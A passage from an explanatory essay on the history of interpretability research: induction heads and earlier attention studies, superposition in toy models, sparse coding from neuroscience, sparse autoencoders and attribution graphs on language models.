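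The derivation uses none of the standard tools for analysing binaries, and its matrix algebra would be the same without the analogy to compiled programs. The analogy therefore influenced how the work was framed. It was useful because it set the demanding goal of explaining the computation from end to end, when describing the attention patterns might otherwise have seemed enough.

Many researchers in natural language processing had described attention patterns before the circuits team began studying language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts the history of interpretability research in that field. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found correlations between attention and grammatical structure, Voita and colleagues found causal evidence of a connection, and Kovaleva and colleagues catalogued heads with predictable patterns. Others argued about whether attention weights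 explain a model's output at all. The field had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and had already debated correlation versus causation and single neurons versus larger structures.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits researchers came from computer vision and entered language-model interpretability without engaging with the people already working on it. Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image model's output. Circuits work broke with common practice in vision, but they say its goals and methods in language continued what others were already doing. They note that popular guides often begin the history of language-model interpretability in 2021 or 2022, and that Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, a method of swapping internal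 activations between runs, although two groups had used it in 2020.

Both authors belong to the older community, and Wiegreffe took part in the debate about attention. But they give specific examples of the newcomers' habits, and their account fits the way the history of circuits work is often told, as a line from InceptionV1 to transformers with no other influences.

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues say that they follow the lead of several earlier papers on attention heads and benefited from them. They also adapted "skip-trigram" from "skip-gram", a term used in research on word embeddings. Olsson and colleagues write that researchers already widely accepted that previous-token heads, one of the induction circuit's two parts, form in many transformers. They also cite older reports of translation models that attend to the word they are about to translate, which in hindsight resembles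 what their own translation head does.

The paper also addresses the dispute about attention. Attention patterns are easy to interpret when heads act alone, but they are misleading when heads compose. For example, a previous-token head's pattern shows only that it attends to the previous token, not that a later head depends on it to find repeated text. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the paper's account of induction heads was new because it explained how a pair of heads works together, while earlier researchers had described individual heads.

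They also mention a stricter standard, now favoured by some researchers on causality, that an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only part of the explanation, which must also cover how the model detects that a text is repeating and what happens between attending to the right token and predicting it. Elhage and colleagues come close to this for their two-layer model, which has little else between input and output. In a model with MLPs, the rest of the path runs through neurons that they couldn't interpret.

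## Superposition: more features than neurons

The circuits team had already found neurons in InceptionV1 that were hard to interpret. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its feature visualizations contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to each of these separately rather than to a visual property they share.

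A circuit in the same network shows how such neurons might arise. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to a clean car detector. This can't be because the network has trouble telling cars from dogs, since it had already separated them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which is present.

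This suggestion relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. It is easy to exaggerate how soon this helps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a claim that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 vectors at 88 to 92 degrees from one another. A bound that Welch published in 1974, and that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, include in their survey, rules this out. Among *d* vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions, at least one pair must satisfy

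$$|w_i\cdot w_j|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

Here the right-hand side is about 0.1, so at least one pair of vectors must be nearly 6 degrees away from a right angle. Keeping all 100,000 vectors within 2 degrees would take at least 800 dimensions. Large language models have more than that, so the general point still holds.

### A network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the number of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is less than *n*, and then tries to restore it:

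$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature *i*. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

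Without the ReLU, the network stores the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse the data are. Elhage and colleagues explained this with a formula adapted from work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks. The loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls when the network represents more features. The right-hand sum measures interference, the false signals that appear when directions overlap. In a linear network, storing more than *m* features never reduces the total loss.

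The ReLU makes some interference harmless. Suppose only feature *i* is active, with value 1. Output *j* should be zero, but before the ReLU it is $W_i\cdot W_j+b_j$. If this is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero. Directions more than 90 degrees apart therefore don't interfere with each other, and a negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps. This only works reliably when one feature is active at a time, which is why sparsity matters.

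In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the ReLU made no difference when every feature was always active, and the network stored the five most important features. As the features became sparser, the network began to store less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When the features were very sparse, even the most important ones shared dimensions.

### When sharing a dimension pays

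Two features and one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. Shi and colleagues simplify further by making each feature 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. If *W* is (1, −1), the hidden number is $x_1-x_2$. A positive number means that the first feature is active, and a negative one means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, the expected losses are:

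| *W* | What the network stores | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Only the first feature | *Ip* |
| (0, 1) | Only the second feature | *p* |
| (1, −1) | Both, in superposition | (1 + *I*)*p*² |

When the two features are equally important, superposition has the lowest loss if *p* is below 0.5. When one is four times as important as the other, superposition is best only if *p* is below 0.2. Above that, the network should drop the less important feature and give the other its own dimension.

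Elhage and colleagues compared the same three options for their own data and found a phase change, meaning a sudden jump. Each option has its own loss curve, and the best option switches where two curves cross. Networks they trained across a range of sparsities and importances showed a similar pattern.

Comparing only three fixed options can make the switch look more sudden than it is. In the simplified example with *I* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.2, storing one feature and storing both have the same loss, 0.05, but a second weight of about −0.7 gives a lower loss, 0.04. In a comment published with the article, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported an exact solution for the original data, without the bias. He found that the best weights move smoothly across one of the boundaries but appear to jump at another. He also found that when the features are dense and both are important, the two weights can be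 nearly equal, so that the network stores a blend of the features, which is not one of the three options.

### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only two, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

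In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Let each vector have a squared length of 1.447, and let each output have a bias of −0.447. These values restore a single feature of value 1 exactly. Its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Each of its neighbours gets

$$1.447\cos 72^\circ-0.447=0$$

and the two features 144 degrees away get −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0. If A to E are the features in order around the pentagon, the outputs for several inputs are:

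| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, C = 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are active together, both disappear, and a false signal of about 0.45 appears for B, which lies between them. When all five are active, they cancel completely, so no decoder could distinguish this input from an empty one. The bias also shrinks weak signals, so a feature active on its own vanishes if its value is below about 0.31. A network trained on values spread between 0 and 1 therefore has to compromise between removing interference and keeping weak features.

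If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs contain no active features, 20% contain one, and only 2% contain more, so the pentagon works well. If each feature is active half the time, more than 80% of inputs contain at least two active features, and the errors in the lower rows become common.

The pentagon is better evidence of a sudden change than the one-dimensional case. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features gradually rarer. At first the pentagon deformed smoothly as the other directions moved closer to the rare one. When the rare feature was about 2.5 times less frequent than the others, the best solution became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement on either side of this point, which let the researchers plot both loss curves and see them cross.

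For larger networks, they measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature *i* itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, one of a pair pointing in opposite directions scores 1/2, and one at a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at particular fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedrons. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves. Elhage and colleagues called the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and thought some of it was probably specific to the toy model.

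The basic results are easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI all did so independently, though Redwood found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

### Calculating with mixed neurons

The hidden layer of the pentagon network has no privileged basis, so the network can't be used to explain why some neurons represent a single feature and others are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well. Each neuron then represented a single feature when features were dense, but when they were sparser, some neurons represented several, often in the same network as neurons that represented only one.

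They also tested whether a network can calculate with features in superposition. The task was to output the absolute value of every feature, which normally takes two neurons per feature:

$$|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Forty neurons can do this exactly for only 20 features, but when the inputs were sparse enough, a network with 40 neurons learned to do it approximately for more than 40.

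Part of its method was to divide the interference unequally. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, giving the correct 1 for A and a false 4 for B. If B is −1, the activation is ½, giving the correct 1 for B and only a false ¼ for A. A second neuron strongly inhibits B's output whenever A is positive, and the ReLU removes the negative result.

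Many of the toy neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would therefore appear to come from a single feature, and their weaker ones from a mixture of features. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

### Compressed sensing and distributed codes

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If at most *k* of the *n* numbers are nonzero, roughly *k* log(*n*/*k*) suitable measurements can be enough. The toy network solves a similar problem with much weaker tools, a matrix and a ReLU, whereas a compressed-sensing program runs a new optimization for each input. Unlike compressed sensing, which treats all features alike, the network also learns to ignore unimportant ones.

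The number of dimensions needed to recover features depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to *k*² to recover every combination of *k* active features, while sparse optimization needs a number proportional to *k*, up to a logarithmic factor. In their one-dimensional example, the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU explains 99% when each feature is active 1% of the time. Failing to find a feature with a linear readout therefore doesn't show that it is absent.

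Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing to derive a limit on superposition. Under certain conditions on *W*, a known lower bound on the number of measurements implies that the number of dimensions *m* must be at least proportional to −*np* ln *p*, where *n* is the number of features and *p* is the probability that a feature is active. Without the unknown constant, the limit is about 22 features per dimension when *p* is 1%, and about 145 when it is 0.1%. Compressed sensing also gave them a reason to expect that $W^{\mathsf T}$ would work as a decoder. For their main results, it mostly gave them a reason to think superposition was possible. They obtained those results by training networks and comparing losses, guided by a formula from research on linear networks.

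Neuroscience contributed less to the derivation. Elhage and colleagues illustrate its distributed codes with sixteen stimuli, four shapes in four colours. A local code would use sixteen neurons, one per stimulus. Four shape neurons and four colour neurons could also represent them all, as could four on/off neurons, which have sixteen possible patterns. People call both of the shorter codes "distributed", but only the four-neuron code resembles superposition. A code can even use every neuron for every stimulus and still keep all its features at right angles.

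Their results depend on the probability that features occur together, which was not a central concept in the neuroscience they had read. The assumption that features are sparse is more closely connected to neuroscience, because they trace it to Bruno Olshausen's work on vision and natural images. They also argue for it directly, since most places in an image contain no dog's head. Distributed and population codes therefore influenced only the framing, with sparsity as a partial exception.

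The resemblance to neuroscience can also mislead, because similar observations have nearly opposite explanations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats mixed selectivity as the neuroscientists' name for polysemanticity. But according to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), neuroscientists have argued that mixed selectivity gives a population of neurons high-dimensional, flexible representations. In superposition, neurons mix features because the layer has too few dimensions.

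The closest precursor came from research on language, where Arora and colleagues had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings. The first version of the toy-model article doesn't mention this work and traces the hypothesis to polysemantic neurons. In a revised version, Elhage and colleagues call Arora's work the earliest reference they know of, and thank two readers for pointing out related work they had missed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also identifies Arora's work as an early form of the modern concept. But Elhage and colleagues apparently recognized the connection only after publishing, so there is little sign that they used it.

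### Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

A neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate both features' directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions, and also require that a single decoder can recover the features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same distinction.

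*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and attributes polysemanticity to the fact that the same space can be described with different axes. Its examples come from the image classifier ResNet50, where one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The argument works well for the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, but less well for neurons with an activation function, which encourages features to line up with the neurons, as the paper partly accepts.

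Rotation could also explain the car circuit. The circuit shows that the car feature stopped lining up with a neuron, but not that the next layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons may also be accidents of training. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that the random initial weights can produce such neurons even when a layer has room for every feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes another hypothesis, that noise during training, for example from dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, encourages a network to keep each feature in several neurons as a backup. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer made small networks monosemantic by changing how they initialized and trained them, in some cases apparently without hurting performance. Removing polysemanticity would usually make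 a network of the same size perform worse if superposition is the main cause, but could do little harm if accidents of training are.

### Are features really directions?

The toy model assumes that each feature has one direction, but some properties may need more. The months of the year, for example, form a cycle, which a circle in a plane represents more naturally than twelve unrelated directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) partly reconciles such shapes with superposition. Most of the toy experiments used features that occur independently. When features tend to occur together, their overlap can strengthen the correct signal instead of adding noise. Small networks trained on correlated features arranged them in clusters of related meanings and in cycles, as real language models do. The original toy experiments had found that correlated features lie side by side when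 they cannot be at right angles, but the main theory treated interference as harmful.

A network could also pack information in ways that have no fixed directions at all. Elhage and colleagues give an example that stores two numbers between 0 and 1 in one:

$$t=\frac{\lfloor Zx\rfloor+y}{Z}$$

With *Z* = 10, *x* = 0.37 and *y* = 0.62, this gives *t* = 0.362. The first decimal place gives a rough value for *x* (0.3), and the remaining digits give *y* (0.62). "Toy Models of Superposition" argues that networks probably don't do much of this, because a later layer would have to decode *x* and *y* before using them, while a single neuron can read a direction immediately.

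A model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello provided an unplanned test of the hypothesis that features are directions. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear readout, which was evidence against the hypothesis. Olah suggested that the model might use different features from the ones they were looking for. Neel Nanda then found that a linear readout works if it identifies whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. This supported the hypothesis, and the result could have gone against it. But the episode also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute, since researchers can always explain a failed search by saying that they looked for the wrong features.

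### Evidence from real models

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their theory fits several observations. The share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises in later layers, whose features are more specific and therefore rarer. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they separate rare cases such as "die" in English from "die" in German. These observations predate the theory, so they are weaker evidence for it than successful predictions would be.

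The best indirect argument is that language models seem to need more features than they have neurons. They store information about many people, including some who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, and there are presumably more such people than neurons. If each person has a feature, the features can't all have their own neurons. But a model might represent a person as a combination of shared properties, such as a profession, a country and a period, much as a few shape and colour neurons can represent many coloured shapes. The number of features therefore depends on what qualifies as one. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

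"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports a possible link between superposition and adversarial examples. As superposition formed in the toy networks, their vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in the input more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Interference explains this, because an attacker can slightly change many unimportant features that all overlap with an important one. The paper is hesitant to extend this explanation to real networks, since other good explanations exist.

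More direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which find many directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that some of these directions causally influence a model's behaviour, but still classes superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact". Shi and colleagues' survey gives one reason for caution, citing Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, so good scores don't establish that the directions are the ones the model uses.

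## Sparse coding: a method from visual neuroscience applied to language models

Hubel and Wiesel described what simple cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to, but they didn't explain why a brain would have cells like that. In 1996 Olshausen and Field proposed a reason in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* and tested it on photographs. Interpretability researchers now solve nearly the same mathematical problem when they train a sparse autoencoder on a language model.

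### Learning edges from photographs

A simple cell's receptive field covers a small area, has a preferred orientation, and responds to detail at a particular scale. Olshausen and Field suspected that all three properties follow from requiring a code to preserve the information in an image and to describe each image with few active elements. The second requirement resembles Barlow's second dogma, and they cite his work on efficient codes.

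They treated a patch of an image, *I*, as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$. The patterns are the same for every image, and the weights $a_i$ change from one image to the next. Learning minimizes

$$E=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\Big(I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes spreading activity over many patterns; σ is a scaling constant and λ sets how much sparsity matters. They tried three versions of *S*, including the absolute value, and got similar results with each.

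Penalising the absolute values of the weights favours sparse codes. For example, the pairs of weights (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have squares that add up to 25, but their absolute values add up to 5 and 7, so the penalty is lower for the pair that uses only one pattern.

During training, the program holds the patterns fixed while it searches for the best weights for each image. After every 100 images, it adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field ran this on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the 192 patterns had settled, and most of them looked like short edges or stripes at various positions, angles and scales.

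The patterns matched simple cells well but imperfectly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells, and responded to a somewhat narrower range of scales. Principal components analysis, a standard alternative that finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, did much worse. Its patterns extended over the whole patch and looked the same when the researchers scrambled the images in a way that destroys edges.

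They also made artificial images out of known patterns, and the algorithm recovered those patterns even when they overlapped.

The experiment shows that sparsity is enough to produce edge detectors from natural images, but not that the cortex uses a sparse code. Olshausen and Field also left some things unexplained, including complex cells and why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition.

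### The same loss, with a faster encoder

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector *x* of activations from a language model and computes

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

The encoder $W_e$ turns the activations into a longer list *f* of feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder $W_d$ has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction, and it adds up the active columns to rebuild the original vector. The biases $b_e$ and $b_d$ are also learned. Training minimizes

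$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many activation vectors. This is the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used on a small language model. If Olshausen and Field's *S* is the absolute value, the two losses have the same form.

| | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A patch of 256 pixels | The activations of 512 neurons on one token |
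| Error term | Squared reconstruction error | Squared reconstruction error |
| Sparsity term | One of three functions, including the absolute value | The sum of the feature activations, which are never negative |
| How the program finds the weights | A separate search for each image | One pass through the encoder |
| Length of each pattern or direction | Adjusted to keep the weights' variances equal | Fixed at 1 |
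| Number of elements | 192 | 512 to 131,072 |

If the length were not fixed, the program could halve every feature activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Olshausen and Field's adjustment also prevents this.

The encoder is the biggest change to the algorithm. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its activations are (3, 4). These could come from the first two features, active at 3 and 4 for a total of 7, or from the third alone, active at 5. Olshausen and Field's search would compare the options and choose the third feature because its total is lower. An encoder has to find that answer in one step. If it only measured the activations along each direction, it would get 3, 4 and 5 and activate all three features.

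A trained encoder avoids some of this confusion because its weights can differ from the decoder's. Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder weights for features with similar directions pointed further apart, which helped to distinguish the features. In a replication published with the article, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between each feature's encoder and decoder weights.

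Bricken and colleagues tried several classic search methods before choosing the autoencoder, which handles billions of examples better. They also worried that a powerful search might recover features that the language model itself can't use, since the model has only simple layers. An autoencoder, by contrast, is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers.

In both versions, the penalty has the side effect that the method tends to underestimate how active a feature is. In the example, with λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the third feature's activation is 4.5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

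The two projects also apply the mathematics in opposite directions. In the usual neuroscience account, each element of the sparse code corresponds to a neuron. Interpretability researchers start with neurons that mix features and look for a sparse code in their activity.

### From visual cortex to word vectors

Between 1996 and 2023, sparse coding developed mostly through research on language. Computer scientists call learning the elements of a sparse code "dictionary learning". *Representation Learning* (2019), a statistical review, presents Olshausen and Field's model as a generalization of factor analysis, an older statistical method, and credits it with a profound impact on several fields besides neuroscience.

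Several groups applied sparse coding to word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Faruqui and colleagues did so in 2015, Arora and colleagues used it to find "discourse atoms", and Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder in 2018. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), with Olshausen himself as last author, decomposed 300-dimensional word vectors into factors with recognizable meanings. The vector for "apple" contained factors for technology, fruit, dessert and living things.

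They also tested the factors by adding them to word vectors. Adding the "female" factor to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" gave "ambulance". They could interpret somewhat more than 90% of the factors.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, again with Olshausen, applied the method to BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers. They learned one dictionary for all the layers because each layer adds to the output of the earlier ones. One factor came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At the input it responded to every sense of the word, but by the fourth layer its activation alone identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%. They also found a factor they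 hadn't expected, which responded to measurements converted into other units, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

The toy-model work on superposition revived interest in the method by suggesting it as a way to recover hidden features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features, and it recovered them almost exactly. Olshausen and Field had used artificial images for the same kind of test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, builds on that work. It describes its task as equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, a problem for which it cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper.

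Papers in this line of work consistently cite their predecessors. Zhang and colleagues cite both of Olshausen and Field's papers when they introduce dictionary learning as their tool. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), a later study of sparse-autoencoder features, also cites both. Bricken and colleagues describe the work on word embeddings and BERT as part of the tradition they build on, and thank Olshausen for comments. Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) lists neuroscience among the fields whose methods the project extends.

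Sparse coding influenced the design of sparse autoencoders, but indirectly. By 2023 it was as much a part of statistics and computer science as of neuroscience, and someone who knew only compressed sensing could have arrived at a similar loss function. The autoencoders also don't rely on any facts about the brain, so they would work just as well if visual cortex turned out not to use a sparse code.

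### A one-layer model in detail

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they considered the simplest language model that researchers didn't understand. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features.

The researchers had first hoped to build models whose neurons each had one clear meaning, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a single on/off neuron has to help predict the next token, and there are four equally common situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in one of them, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the neuron to fire in two situations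 rather than one, which makes its meaning ambiguous.

The best-documented feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a tiny part of what activates it. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to a high value made the model produce Arabic script.

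These tests of the feature's effects are the strongest part of the evidence, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how they affect the output. The agreement between when a feature fires and what it causes is therefore an independent check.

Bricken and colleagues picked the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to test. To find out whether ordinary features were as clear, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The sample was small (162 features and neurons in total) and Jermyn belonged to the team, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

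Bricken and colleagues also replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Both figures make the method look better than it is, because the comparison is with deleting the MLP's output entirely, a very low standard. They mention that a small MLP trained from scratch could reach similarly high percentages. Some of the features that contribute to the total are also hard to interpret.

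A second transformer, trained from a different random start, gave similar features. The median correlation between a feature in the first model and its closest match in the second was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This supports universality, but only in its weakest form, because the two models had the same design and training data.

### Larger models and attribution graphs

In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude generated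 responses identifying itself as the bridge.

The dictionaries were still incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Roughly 65% of the features in that dictionary never activated.

A list of features for one layer also doesn't explain how the model gets from one feature to another, because an MLP's nonlinear neurons lie in between. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in March 2025, deals with this by replacing the MLPs. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The researchers then build a graph for one prompt:

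1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors used in normalization.
2. They run the replacement with those values frozen, and add an error term at each layer to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The final output is then identical to the original model's.
3. With everything else frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. These contributions become the arrows of the graph.
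4. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output, and group related features by hand.

The size of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight along all the linear routes between them. It is the same calculation that Cammarata and colleagues used to find which neurons had activated a curve detector. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1.5.

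The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested the graph by replacing the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". Other graphs in the paper cover planning in rhyming poems.

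Without the error terms, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also can't show why a head attended where it did, which the induction-head work had explained.

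### Do the features belong to the model?

The features a sparse autoencoder finds might reflect structure in the text rather than in the network. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. But when Claude wrote and tested explanations automatically, features from the shuffled network got a higher median score than those from the original network, because single-token features are easy to explain correctly.

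*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, made this problem much more prominent in 2025. Across several sizes of the open Pythia models, autoencoders for random and trained networks got similar automatic scores. This seriously weakens the scores as evidence. It weakens the case for a feature like the Arabic one less, since a random network has no meaningful effects on its output for a feature to match.

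The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they found that it responded to base64 that decodes into readable text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that the model has tight clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary gives a useful summary of each cluster.

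Splitting may instead come from the penalty. Suppose a model represents the word "the" and the topic of physics separately, with directions at right angles. When both are active at 1, the penalty is 2. A dictionary with spare capacity can add a feature for "the" in physics texts, pointing halfway between them. Using that feature alone reduces the penalty to √2, or about 1.41, so training selects it even though the model never combined the two. Bricken and colleagues recognized this possibility but thought many such features were real, because physics texts use different nouns after "the" and a dedicated feature allows more specific predictions.

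Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may be no correct dictionary size. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, and it broke an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". Dictionaries of several sizes would still be useful, but researchers would find it hard to say they had listed all of a model's features. The prospect of a complete list was a large part of the method's original appeal for safety.

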